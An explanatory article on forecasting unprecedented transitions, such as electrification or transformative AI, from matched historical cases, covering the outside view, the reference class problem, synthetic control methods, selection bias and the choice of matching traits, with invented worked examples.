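# Forecasting unprecedented transitions from matched historical cases

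## What a matched reference class is

Reference class forecasting means predicting an event's outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar events. A surveyor does this when valuing a house from the sale prices of comparable houses, and a life insurer does it when setting a premium from the death rate of people the customer's age. With a matched reference class, the forecaster measures the same set of traits for the coming event and for past ones, then averages the past outcomes, giving more weight to events whose traits are closer to those of the coming event.

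The method is much less reliable when the event is a transition, meaning a large, lasting change in how a system behaves, such as electrification, a new pandemic or the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform an economy. Forecasters can seldom work out from theory how such a change will go, so they turn to history. The transition they want to forecast is the target case. The past cases are completed transitions with known outcomes, and the pool is the set of past cases that may receive weight in the forecast.

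### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of evidence a forecaster may have. Singular information describes the case itself, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. Reasoning from the details of the case later became known as the inside view, and treating the case as one of many became known as the outside view.

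In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes how he discovered the difference. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, each member wrote down how much longer the draft would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had done from the same point. Fox, who had shared the group's optimism until then, recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team finished the book eight years later.

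Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke, and one case from one man's memory proves very little. The better argument is that records of past projects already include the effects of mishaps, even the kinds nobody would think to list. A project finishes on time only if nothing serious goes wrong. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65 percent, yet a planner who considers them one at a time will think each is unlikely. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) traced overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

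Taking the outside view does not mean throwing away what one knows about the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates the distribution of its outcomes, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, and judges how well such estimates predict outcomes, expressed as a correlation ρ. The last step pulls the intuitive estimate toward the class average:

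forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The publisher believes that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80 percent of the time, so ρ is about 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If ρ were 0, the forecast would be the class average, whatever the publisher thought of the book. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion and had not tested it systematically.

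Where a good model of the case exists, the inside view is much more accurate than the outside view. Astronomers predict an eclipse from the motions of the earth and moon, without asking how often eclipses occur. The forum post *The Outside View isn’t magic* distinguishes gaps in a model, which tend to close when people meet the same situation regularly and refine the model, from human biases, which persist. Nobody can refine a model this way for a transition that happens once, so forecasters have good reason to consult past cases, provided they can say which ones count.

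### One event, many classes

Any event belongs to indefinitely many classes. The frequency of an outcome differs from class to class, and nothing about the event determines which class is correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

The Victorian logician John Venn posed the reference class problem with an imaginary John Smith, a man of thirty who lives in India and has cancer. Suppose that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. All three figures can be true, and Smith belongs to all three groups. Venn advised picking the class that shares as many attributes as possible with the individual while still being large enough to yield stable averages.

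Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, turned much the same advice into a rule in 1949. His example was a man of forty with tuberculosis, whose estimated chance of dying depends on whether one looks up men of forty or people with tuberculosis. The blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes his rule, which is to use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics." In this example, that class is men of forty with tuberculosis, provided there are reliable records for them.

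The rule works well when the classes are nested, but it breaks down when they overlap and nobody has figures for the members they share. Venn gave the example of a consumptive Englishman deciding whether to live in Madeira. Suppose nine in ten English people are harmed by living there, while nine in ten consumptives benefit. Both statistics could be true whether nearly all consumptive English people died there or nearly all recovered. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin 2010) gives a modern version, in which Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn 2019) addresses cases like these, where good frequencies are available for two classes but not for their intersection. Transitions tend to resemble Venn's Madeira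 case. A new technology may share its breadth of use with electricity and its speed of copying with software, and there may be no earlier technology that had both.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects other interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency. He finds versions of it in the classical interpretation, which counts equally possible outcomes, and in the logical one, which measures how far evidence supports a claim. He also finds it in interpretations of probability as a physical tendency or a personal degree of belief. Some variants of these views avoid the problem, but in Hájek's judgment they do so only by leaving it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic. There is then no single "probability that Smith dies", only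 the probability that he dies given that he has cancer, or given that he lives in India, and these probabilities can differ without contradiction. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which condition a person should act on.

That remaining question is the one that matters to a forecaster. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) raises it against a proposal to interpret probabilities in medicine as a doctor's credences about individual patients, since the doctor must still decide which facts about the patient should shape the credence.

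### Why the narrowest class can be the wrong one

In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) illustrates the problem with an imagined lawsuit. A plaintiff who developed cancer after a chemical spill wants to show that the spill doubled her risk. She compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, because their background risk is low. The defendant points out that she smokes. Using every known fact about her would leave a class of one person, which is too small to provide any statistics.

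Cheng proposes treating the choice of class as model selection, the statistical task of deciding how complicated a curve to draw through a set of points. A very wiggly curve follows the random noise in the data and predicts new points badly, while a very simple one misses the real pattern. Cheng argues that an overly narrow class fails like the wiggly curve and an overly broad class fails like the simple one.

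A small invented example puts numbers on this. A forecaster wants to know how many years a new household technology will take to reach half of all homes. Suppose the right expectation, given everything relevant about it, is μ = 40 years, which the forecaster does not know. A class of n independent cases comes from a population with mean m and standard deviation s. If the forecaster uses the average of those n cases as the estimate, its expected squared error is

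(m − μ)² + s²/n

The term (m − μ)² is the squared bias, the error from averaging over cases unlike the target. The term s²/n is the variance, the error from having few cases.

| Class | n | m | s | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All household technologies | 25 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 16 | 116 |
| Those that need a network | 9 | 37 | 15 | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Those that need a network and new wiring | 2 | 40 | 12 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
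| The single closest precedent | 1 | 40 | 12 | 0 | 144 | 144 |

Each narrowing of the class lowers the bias but raises the variance, because fewer cases remain to average out each other's peculiarities. The intermediate class has the smallest typical error, about six years. The single closest precedent has no bias, but its variance is so high that its typical error is larger than that of the class containing every household technology.

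The bias column depends on μ, which the forecaster is trying to find. Model selection criteria avoid this problem by scoring each candidate on its fit to the data, with a penalty for complexity. Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the single best model this way, but courts don't need to, since they only have to decide which side's proposed class is better. Franklin's reply to Cheng focuses on feature selection, or deciding which attributes bear on the outcome, rather than on whole classes.

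Either approach needs many cases with known outcomes. A court valuing a house may have thousands of sales to compare. A forecaster with a dozen past transitions will often find that the criteria barely separate one class from another, and must then use judgment for much of what Cheng hoped to settle without it. Weighting cases by degree instead of simply including or excluding them, as in synthetic control (a weighted average of several cases, chosen to resemble a single case), does not remove the trade-off, because putting most of the weight on a few close cases has much the same effect as narrowing the class.

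### What matching assumes

Statisticians describe matching with a pair of outcomes for each case. Y(1) is the outcome with the transition and Y(0) is the outcome without it. For a country that electrified, Y(1) might be its output per worker thirty years later, and Y(0) what its output per worker would have been by then if it had not electrified. The effect of electrification is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes for the same country.

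Most studies that use matching are looking for a missing Y(0). They take a country that electrified and find similar countries that did not. Forecasting a transition usually calls for something else, the target case's Y(1), which lies in the future. The forecaster borrows it from past cases, whose Y(1) is on record. Writing X for the matching traits, the borrowing is sound if

E[Y(1) | X = x, target case] = E[Y(1) | X = x, past case]

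Here E means the expected value. In words, if a past case and a future case have the same trait values, the expected outcome is the same for both. Matching on observables relies on this, so it assumes that the measured traits capture every difference that matters.

Confounders make the assumption fail. In a study of effects, a confounder is a feature that influences both whether a case undergoes the transition and how it turns out. If rich countries electrified early and would have grown quickly anyway, growth that came from wealth will look like an effect of electricity in a crude comparison. Matching on wealth corrects this error. The greater risk for a forecaster is a hidden confounder, an unmeasured feature that affects the outcome and differs between the past cases and the target case.

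Suppose electrification raises output by 20 percent in countries with a skilled workforce and by 4 percent elsewhere, and that three-quarters of the past cases had a skilled workforce. The average gain across the past cases is then 16 percent. The forecast for a target country without a skilled workforce should be 4 percent, however closely the country resembles the past cases in income and population. Adding past cases with the same mix of skills would make the 16 percent estimate more precise but no closer to 4 percent.

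Matching also needs overlap, which means the pool must contain cases with trait values like the target's. Otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation describes cases that do not exist. Forecasters often have no single good match, so they average several dissimilar cases whose mean trait values match the target's. They then also assume that outcomes change in proportion to traits, so that a case halfway between two others would have an outcome halfway between theirs.

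### Three senses of "unprecedented"

People call a coming transition unprecedented for different reasons, and the reasons do different damage to these assumptions.

An unprecedented transition may be larger than any past case, like a pathogen that spreads faster than any on record, and overlap then fails. An average with non-negative weights can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so if past transitions raised annual growth by one, two and three percentage points, no such average of them can forecast five. The same limit applies to traits. A target with a more extreme value than any past case lies outside the convex hull, the set of trait values that such averages can reach.

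Kahneman and Tversky anticipated the complaint that their procedure would hardly ever predict an outcome beyond all previous ones. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones as exceptional. This is a strong reply for a publisher with hundreds of books, but a weaker one for someone who faces a single transition and for whom missing the extreme would be the worst mistake. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) also acknowledges that the outside view can miss outcomes without historical precedent, but says this happens in "very few instances". That may be right for bridges and railways, but an unprecedented transition is the kind of event most likely to be one of those exceptions.

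A transition may instead be a new combination of familiar features. Every trait value falls within the historical range, so there is overlap on each trait, but no past case had them all together, as with the consumptive Englishman in Madeira. Averaging past cases can sometimes hide this gap. If one case is high on the first trait and low on the second, and another is the reverse, their mean can match a target that is middling on both. A forecast from that mean relies on the assumption that outcomes change in proportion to traits. This assumption can fail, as when two drugs that are each safe alone are dangerous together.

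Or the transition may be new in kind, with a feature that matters to the outcome and that no past case had, so the historical record has no direct information about the feature's effect. If the forecaster leaves this feature off the list of matching traits, it becomes a hidden confounder, and the forecast can be badly wrong even when the match looks perfect. If the forecaster includes it, no past case matches on that trait and overlap fails.

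Kahneman and Tversky called problems "essentially unique" when little or no relevant distributional information exists. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia, and they thought an expert had to forecast these from singular information alone. For novel products, they suggested a partial solution, which is to forecast a different quantity. Development costs are hard to compare across technologies, but percentage budget overruns are easier to compare. Similarly, a forecast for leukemia could draw on the time it took to find cures for other diseases. Whether an event is new in kind therefore depends partly on how the forecaster describes it. With a loose enough description, a forecaster can find precedents for anything, but using such a broad class introduces bias.

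## Defining the forecast and collecting past cases

A forecaster needs to decide what to predict before collecting any cases. A forecast about a country's electrification could predict whether and when it will happen, how much it will raise output, or what path output will follow year by year. Each of these needs its own pool of past cases, because a pool that suits one can be badly misleading about another.

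### Three quantities, three pools

To forecast whether a transition will happen, a forecaster needs cases where it could have happened but didn't. A set of collapsed states, for example, can't show how often states collapse. The State Failure Task Force, a group of academics set up in 1994 as consultants to the CIA, tried to predict which governments would collapse. King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, reviewed its work and found that its probabilities were much too high because of how the group built and used its pool of cases.

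Forecasting when a transition will happen also requires the cases in which it has not happened yet. Suppose three technologies took 10, 20 and 30 years to spread through an industry, while two others have not done so after 40 years. The three finished cases average 20 years, but the median of all five is 30 years, however long the last two take.

A forecast of an effect's size uses a pool of completed transitions, each with a good enough record to separate the effect from what would have happened anyway. *postshock* (Wang and Eck, 2026) describes software that estimates the effect of each past shock and adds a weighted average of those effects to an ordinary forecast for the target. The result applies only if the transition happens. If past transitions raised output by 20 percent and a new one has a 30 percent chance of occurring, the expected rise is 6 percent.

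A path forecast needs past cases with regular measurements before and after the change. A list of final outcomes would not distinguish a country that doubled its output steadily over thirty years from one that stayed flat for two decades and then doubled its output in the third.

### Why ordinary synthetic control looks backward

Researchers normally use synthetic control to estimate what a changed case would have done without the change, although the method also seems well suited to path forecasts. *From Control to Treatment* (Shen, 2026) illustrates the usual approach with American football stadiums during the COVID-19 pandemic. Baltimore admitted spectators from November 1, 2020. An analyst estimates what the city's COVID-19 case counts would have been with the stadium closed by finding a weighted average of counts in closed-stadium cities that tracked Baltimore's before the season. The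 analyst then follows the same average after Baltimore opened. The gap between Baltimore's actual counts and the average is the estimated effect of opening.

Buffalo kept its stadium closed. Officials considering opening it would have wanted to know Y(1), the outcome with the stadium open, but an average of closed cities estimates only Y(0), the outcome with it closed. *Synthetic Blips* (2022) points out that synthetic control studies assume nothing about outcomes with the intervention, because they only try to estimate outcomes without it. A close match between Buffalo and other closed cities therefore gives no reason to expect the match to hold after opening. In *Using Synthetic Controls*, Abadie (2021) warns more generally that perfunctory applications that ignore the context and the characteristics of the data can mislead.

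### Synthetic interventions

*Synthetic Interventions* (Agarwal, Shah and Shen, 2020) introduced a way to estimate the missing Y(1). For Buffalo, the analyst takes cities that opened their stadiums and finds weights that make their combined counts track Buffalo's during the months when every stadium was closed. The analyst then applies the same weights to those cities' counts after they opened to estimate Buffalo's counts with an open stadium.

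The difficult step is learning the weights in one regime and using them in another. Agarwal and colleagues justify it with a model in which the outcome of case i at time t, under regime d, is

Y_it(d) = Σ_a u_ia × v_ta(d) + noise

Here u_ia is the case's value on latent trait a, a feature that affects the outcomes but isn't measured directly. The term v_ta(d) is the influence of that trait at time t, which may differ between open and closed stadiums. The traits do not depend on time or regime, so if Buffalo's traits equal 0.6 times city A's plus 0.4 times city B's, its expected outcome is the same weighted combination of their expected outcomes, whether the stadiums are open or closed.

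Agarwal and colleagues find the weights by principal component regression, which reduces the data to its main patterns before fitting. The weights can be negative and needn't sum to one, so the estimate can fall outside the range of the past cases. The method can therefore be used for a target outside their convex hull, but the forecast then relies more heavily on the model being right.

The method is still retrospective in one respect, because it needs the opened cities' outcomes for the same dates as the estimate. On November 1, it can't produce an estimate for November 8 because the opened cities' counts for that date don't exist yet.

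### Two-way synthetic forecasting

Shen fills this gap with a second set of weights, which run across time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Reduce the noise in the data from before and after the change by keeping only the strongest patterns.
2. Learn the weights across cases, β, from the period before anyone changed, by fitting the target's outcomes to those of the past cases.
3. Learn the weights across time, α, from the past cases after they changed. This means cutting their records into short blocks and fitting the last value in each block to the L values before it.
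4. Take the past cases' latest L outcomes, multiply each by its weight for the case and its weight for the date, and add up the results.

The forecast for the next period is therefore

forecast = Σ_ℓ Σ_j α_ℓ × β_j × Y_jℓ

where j runs over the past cases and ℓ over the latest L dates.

In an invented example with two open cities, the weights across cases are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The weights across time are −0.5 for yesterday and 1.5 for today, so each day's rise is half the previous day's.

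| | Yesterday | Today | Tomorrow (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A, open | 80 | 100 | 110 |
| City B, open | 180 | 200 | 210 |
| Target, if it had been open | 120 | 140 | 150 |

The analyst always gets the same result whether they forecast A and B before or after combining them. Forecasting A and B first and then combining the forecasts gives 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 210 = 150. Combining A and B first gives the target an imagined history of 120 and 140, and extending that history also gives 150.

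For longer horizons, the analyst can feed each forecast back in to produce the next, but errors then build up. The analyst can instead fit a separate rule for each horizon, but this takes longer blocks and so leaves fewer of them to learn from. Either way, using the time weights means assuming that paths after the change follow a fixed linear rule. Trends, cycles and exponential growth follow such a rule, but an S-shaped adoption curve does so only approximately. If the past cases' records end while growth is still exponential, the forecast will miss the levelling off.

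### The stadium test

Shen's data covered 30 cities with professional football stadiums, 19 of which admitted spectators at some point in the 2020 season. The past cases were the six cities whose stadiums had opened to spectators by September 20: Kansas City, Jacksonville, Cleveland, Dallas, Indianapolis and Miami. Shen learned the weights across cases from April 1 to September 10, before any stadium opened, and the weights across time from September 21 up to each decision date. Each forecast covered the next 14 days.

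Shen first tested the method on cities that opened later, using only the data available on the opening date. Most actual paths stayed close to the forecasts. The clearest misses were Cincinnati and Pittsburgh, where cumulative cases rose faster near the end of the two weeks and exceeded the upper limit of the 90 percent prediction interval. Forecasts were generally better for later opening dates, when the six early cities had longer records to learn from.

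Shen then forecast case counts for the 11 cities that never opened their stadiums, as if they had opened. For most of them, the forecast was close to the observed counts. Observed counts rose well above the forecast in Seattle, Buffalo and Green Bay, but Green Bay's figures included a state reporting error and Buffalo's period overlapped a local surge. Shen concludes that opening stadiums caused no large systematic increase in cases, and warns against reading the results as evidence that it reduced them.

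This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of whether weights carry over between regimes. If opening a stadium barely changed case counts, a forecast that ignored the opening might have done about as well. Electrification or a new pandemic would change outcomes far more.

### What has to stay the same

The method requires latent traits to stay the same over time and between regimes, and to have affected the data before the change. A country's rivers, for example, may have little effect on its output before electrification and a large effect once it can build hydroelectric dams. Weights learned from earlier output could then perfectly match a country with rivers to one without. Shen excludes this case by assuming that every pattern relevant to the forecast already appears in the data used to learn the weights. An analyst can check how well the weights fit before the change, but a good fit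 doesn't rule out differences in a trait that had no influence yet.

*Causal Inference Using Factor Models* (2026) and *Counterfactual Forecasting for Panel Data* (Deb, Dwivedi and Basu, 2025) relax the assumption by allowing a case's latent traits to differ with and without the treatment. The second paper forecasts the step counts of people who receive phone prompts to walk. Its method estimates how a person responds from earlier occasions when that person received a prompt. A country that has never electrified has no earlier response to use, so a forecaster has to estimate its response from other cases.

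Shen also assumes that a change in one case doesn't affect the outcome in another. But infections cross county lines, and technologies cross borders even more easily, so a late adopter may benefit from equipment that early adopters made cheap.

Applying the method to history requires an assumption that the stadium study didn't. The cities in that study all went through the same months of the pandemic, so they shared the same influences at each date. Countries that electrified a century apart were under different influences, so a forecaster who lines them up by years since electrification began must assume that the tenth year of electrification works much the same way in both centuries.

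### When no case has had the change

If no past case has gone through the change, the forecaster can still find past cases that resemble the target before the change. But the forecaster has no later outcomes to apply the weights to, and no records from which to learn the weights across time.

Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, distinguishes three problems: evaluating an intervention that took place, predicting its effect in a new setting, and predicting the effect of an intervention nobody has ever experienced. Shen's method addresses the second. In later slides, also titled *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2023) argues that the third requires structural models, which describe the mechanisms producing the outcome and can include new ingredients. The usual methods for evaluating programmes can help with the third only if someone first runs a demonstration programme, which may be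 possible for a tax credit but not for a pandemic.

Defining the change more loosely, as "a new general-purpose technology" rather than "transformative AI", makes electrification a past case. The problem is then how to apply a known effect to a new setting, but broad classes introduce bias. Heckman notes that many treatments combine several components, that researchers rarely separate them, and that knowledge doesn't accumulate across studies when the combinations differ. Electrification combined a new source of power with rewired buildings and redesigned factories. Its average effect doesn't show how much each part contributed, so it is a weak guide to the effect of a technology that shares only some of those parts.

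### Choosing cases without looking at outcomes

Once the quantity and the change are settled, the forecaster should write down a rule for which cases enter the pool before looking at how they turned out. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how choosing cases by their outcomes can mislead. Some scholars had concluded that suppressing labour helped growth because governments tightly controlled labour in fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth in East Asia but 7 percent across the developing world, where more repressive countries tended to grow slightly more slowly.

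A rule for including cases can select on the outcome even when the outcome isn't part of the rule. For example, choosing cases by region and taking only East Asian countries selects for high growth, because those countries grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa.

Geddes also tested an argument by the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and held that threats from abroad help cause revolutions. A forecaster using only those three cases would find a foreign threat every time. Geddes turned to Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol considered necessary and looked for revolutions within twenty years of a serious military defeat. There were eight such defeats, and only Bolivia's in 1935 led to a revolution. Geddes grants that this doesn't refute Skocpol,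 since the countries weren't a random sample and defeat is a crude measure of threat. Still, a forecaster who began with the eight defeats would start from a revolution rate of one in eight, which is very different from what the three revolutions alone would suggest.

The choice of end date can have the same effect. In Geddes's account, the economist Albert Hirschman studied Chilean inflation up to 1961 and argued that countries eventually learn to control inflation. Chile's rate had just fallen from 33 percent in 1959 to 5 percent, then risen to 10 percent. Figures up to 1972 showed no lasting improvement.

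To estimate the chance of a transition, forecasters should include past transitions that failed, stalled or reached only some regions, and set the threshold for success in advance. They can reasonably leave out the failures when estimating how large a completed transition's effect will be. According to *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, debates on the subject sometimes get bogged down in misunderstandings about the dependent variable, the outcome to be explained. Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by first stating the quantity they want to estimate.

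### How a pool of successes inflates a probability

Suppose that over the past two centuries, people expected 60 new technologies to transform an industry, and 12 did. Nine of the 12 successes and 24 of the 48 failures attracted heavy early investment. The forecaster wants to know how likely a new technology with heavy early investment is to succeed.

| Pool | Successes with heavy investment | Failures with heavy investment | Estimated chance |
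|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| All successes, a quarter of failures | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| All 60 technologies | 9 | 24 | 27% |

The middle row is probably closest to what a diligent forecaster would collect, because historians write more about technologies that worked. Failures are therefore underrepresented in the record, which makes success look more common than it was, a problem known as survivorship bias.

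Researchers can deliberately collect cases this way if they correct for it. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend gathering every event and a random sample of non-events when events are rare, often no more than two to five times as many non-events as events. If τ is the true share of successes and ȳ is their share in the pool, their correction amounts to

true odds = pool odds × [τ / (1 − τ)] ÷ [ȳ / (1 − ȳ)]

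In the middle row, the pool odds are 9 to 6, or 1.5. Successes make up 12 of all 60 technologies, so τ is 0.2. They make up 12 of the 24 technologies in the pool, so ȳ is 0.5. The correction factor is therefore (0.2/0.8) × (0.5/0.5), or 0.25. The true odds are 1.5 × 0.25, or 0.375, which is a probability of 27 percent.

The State Failure Task Force collected its data in much this way but left out the correction. King (2005), in *State Failure*, reports that it put the probability of failure at 0.72 for Brazil and 0.45 for Somalia, when the corrected estimates from the same model were 0.11 and 0.04. The uncorrected odds were about 21 times too high in both cases.

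The correction requires a count of all the failures, even if the forecaster studies only some of them in detail, and it assumes that the ones studied are a random sample. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random selection of Americans without the disease. The two groups differ in more than cancer, because the patients also sought care and found the right doctor. Similarly, if historians mostly remember expensive failures, heavy investment will be too common among the failures in the pool, and the corrected probability will be too low. Drawing successes and failures from the same source, such as a trade journal of the period, reduces this problem. Another error arises in small samples, where logistic regression, a standard way to estimate such probabilities, tends to underestimate the probability of rare events.

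### Counting overlapping cases

A pool often contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Geddes's eight defeats involved only four countries, and Bolivia accounts for half of the defeats. Peru and Bolivia lost the same war in 1839 and another in 1883, so the eight defeats came from six wars. In Wang and Eck's example forecast for the oil company ConocoPhillips, four of the five past shocks date from 2008, three of them from September.

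If every pair of cases in a pool of n has the same correlation ρ between their outcomes, the pool is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases when estimating an average. Twelve cases with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.8. However many more the forecaster adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. With so few cases nobody can estimate ρ well, but merging episodes that share a war, a financial crisis or an underlying invention gives a rough count. For a forecast of whether or when, the merged episodes should include those in which nothing happened.

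### Using only what was known at the time

The forecaster should use only information available on the forecast date. Wang and Eck's software doesn't check this, so the analyst has to confirm that each of the target's matching traits was available then, and replace any that wasn't with a forecast or an explicit assumption. Shen didn't use the 14 days being forecast to choose settings or estimate weights.

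The rule is easy to break when testing a method on history. A forecast of electrification dated 1900 shouldn't use output figures that economic historians reconstructed decades later, or count transitions still under way in 1900 as past cases. The criterion for including cases should also be one that someone could have applied in 1900. "Technologies that drew heavy investment in their first ten years" qualifies, but "general-purpose technologies" may be a label that historians applied only after seeing which technologies spread.

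## Choosing which traits to match on

After assembling a pool of past cases, the forecaster has to decide what makes one case more similar to the target than another. Matching on a trait helps when it removes a difference that affects the outcome. Matching on other traits does not help, and matching on some of them makes the forecast worse.

### What matching on a trait does

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, sort traits by their place in a diagram of causes and effects. They want to estimate the effect of a treatment, so they ask how each trait relates to the treatment and to the outcome. A forecast of a transition's outcome has no untreated group, because every case has had the transition or is assumed to have it. The forecaster instead compares the pool of historical cases with the target outside it, so pool membership takes the place of the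 treatment.

The table applies their classification to a forecast of how many years a new household technology will take to reach half of all homes.

| Kind of trait | What matching on it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affects the outcome and differs between the past cases and the target | Removes bias | Price relative to household income |
| Affects the outcome only | Reduces noise | A recession in the launch year |
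| Affects only which cases enter the pool | Can amplify hidden bias | Quality of the surviving sales records |
| Common effect of two causes | Can create bias | Press coverage at launch |
| Measured after the transition | Can create bias | Number of repair shops ten years later |
| Irrelevant | Displaces relevant traits | First letter of the product's name |

The forecaster has to match on price. If most past technologies were cheap for their time and the new one is expensive, an unmatched average will overestimate how quickly it spreads. Recessions are as common among past launches as among new ones, so ignoring them causes no systematic error over many forecasts, but matching on them makes each forecast more precise.

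### Traits that decide which cases enter the pool

Pearl's *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) discusses traits that introduce no bias of their own but enlarge any bias already present. The usual example is a trait that influences who gets a treatment and has no other connection to the outcome. If such a trait accounts for a share R² of the variation in treatment, then in a linear model adjusting for it multiplies the bias from a hidden confounder by

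1 / (1 − R²)

Matching on a trait that accounts for three-quarters of the variation in treatment would make the bias four times as large. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) warns against choosing traits for how well they predict treatment, since traits strongly linked to treatment but weakly linked to the outcome carry the greatest risk.

An invented example shows how this can happen in a forecast. Suppose half of all household technologies meet high demand and reach half of homes in 20 years, while the rest meet low demand and take 40. Nobody has measured demand. Half of each group left good sales records. Historians have studied every technology that either left good records or met high demand, so the pool contains three equal groups:

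| Records | Demand | Years to reach half of homes |
|---|---|---|
| Good | High | 20 |
| Good | Low | 40 |
| Poor | High | 20 |

The right forecast for a new technology of unknown demand is 30 years, and the pool's average is 26.7, an error of 3.3 years. If the new technology has poor records and the forecaster matches on that trait, only the third group remains, so the forecast falls to 20 years and the error triples to 10. This happens because poorly documented technologies got into the pool only when demand for them was high. For a new technology with good records, matching would remove the error, but averaged over both kinds, matching raises the error from 3.3 years to 5.

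### Common effects and late measurements

Matching on press coverage can bias a forecast that would otherwise be unbiased. Suppose that having a famous inventor gets a technology into the history books but doesn't affect how fast it spreads, while usefulness makes it spread faster but doesn't affect whether historians write about it. Suppose also that both attract press coverage. Among technologies with the same coverage, those with famous inventors will then tend to be less useful, since fame accounts for some of their coverage. Past cases drawn from history books will often have famous inventors, so a forecaster who matches on coverage will tend to pick cases that were less useful than the target and underestimate how fast the target will spread.

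Statisticians call a common effect of this kind a collider. In *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, Ding and Miratrix (2014) found that the bias from this structure in linear models tends to be small compared with the bias from confounders. If the real structure differs even mildly from the textbook one, leaving the trait out usually does more harm than including it. They concluded that it is generally better to adjust for a trait measured before treatment. This advice is reasonable for a trait that plausibly affects the outcome, but not for the quality of sales records.

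If press coverage also boosts sales directly, the estimate will be biased whether or not you match on coverage, though in different ways. Cinelli and colleagues show that you can't tell from the diagram alone which bias is larger, and suggest setting plausible limits on the strength of each effect.

Matching on traits measured after a change can mislead more seriously. Infants born to smokers die more often than other infants, but among infants with low birth weight, those born to smokers die less often. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight, and others include malnutrition and birth defects. A low-weight infant whose mother doesn't smoke is more likely to have one of these other problems, which may be more dangerous. An analyst who matched infants on birth weight could wrongly conclude that smoking protects some of them.

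Late measurements also break the rule of using only what is known on the forecast date. Anyone who guesses that a new technology will have many repair shops in ten years has already assumed that it will spread. Early sales are a legitimate trait if the target already has them and the forecaster compares it with past cases at the same stage.

### How irrelevant traits hide relevant ones

A common way to measure similarity is to standardise each trait, so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across cases, and then add up the squared differences between a past case and the target:

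d² = Σ_i (x_i − t_i)²

Here x_i is the past case's value on trait i and t_i is the target's. Suppose the traits are independent and normally distributed, and the target is average on all of them. Each irrelevant trait then adds 1 to the squared distance on average, with a variance of 2. Ten irrelevant traits add 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. A gap of two standard deviations on the one relevant trait adds only 4, which is less than the standard deviation of the total from the ten irrelevant traits.

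Suppose case A matches the target exactly on the relevant trait and case B is two standard deviations away. With ten irrelevant traits in the sum, B is still closer to the target about one time in four. As the pool grows, the good match is less likely to be the nearest case. With one case like A and eleven like B, it is nearest only about 39 percent of the time. If the target is itself one standard deviation from average on each irrelevant trait, the standard deviation of their contribution to the sum rises from 4.5 to 7.7.

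Near-duplicate traits distort the distance between cases in a similar way. Listing income, consumption and output per head as separate traits counts wealth roughly three times and gives the other traits less relative weight.

### When there are too many relevant traits

Close matches become scarcer as traits are added, even if every trait matters. If twelve past cases are spread evenly over the range of one trait, a window covering 8 percent of that range will contain one case on average. With three traits, the window has to cover 44 percent of each trait's range to contain one case, and with ten traits it has to cover 78 percent. The nearest case may then hardly resemble the target.

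Abadie and Imbens (2006), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, studied how this problem changes as the pool grows. With N cases and k continuous traits, the typical gap between a case and its nearest match shrinks in proportion to

N^(−1/k)

Halving the gap therefore takes 2^k times as many cases, which is twice as many for one trait, 32 times for five and 1,024 times for ten. Abadie and Imbens prove an upper limit on the resulting bias that shrinks at the same rate as the gap. Random error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), which is faster than that limit when there are three or more traits, so the bias can then exceed random error even in a very large sample. Traits with only a few possible values don't make the bias shrink more slowly, but in a small pool some cases may still have no exact match on them.

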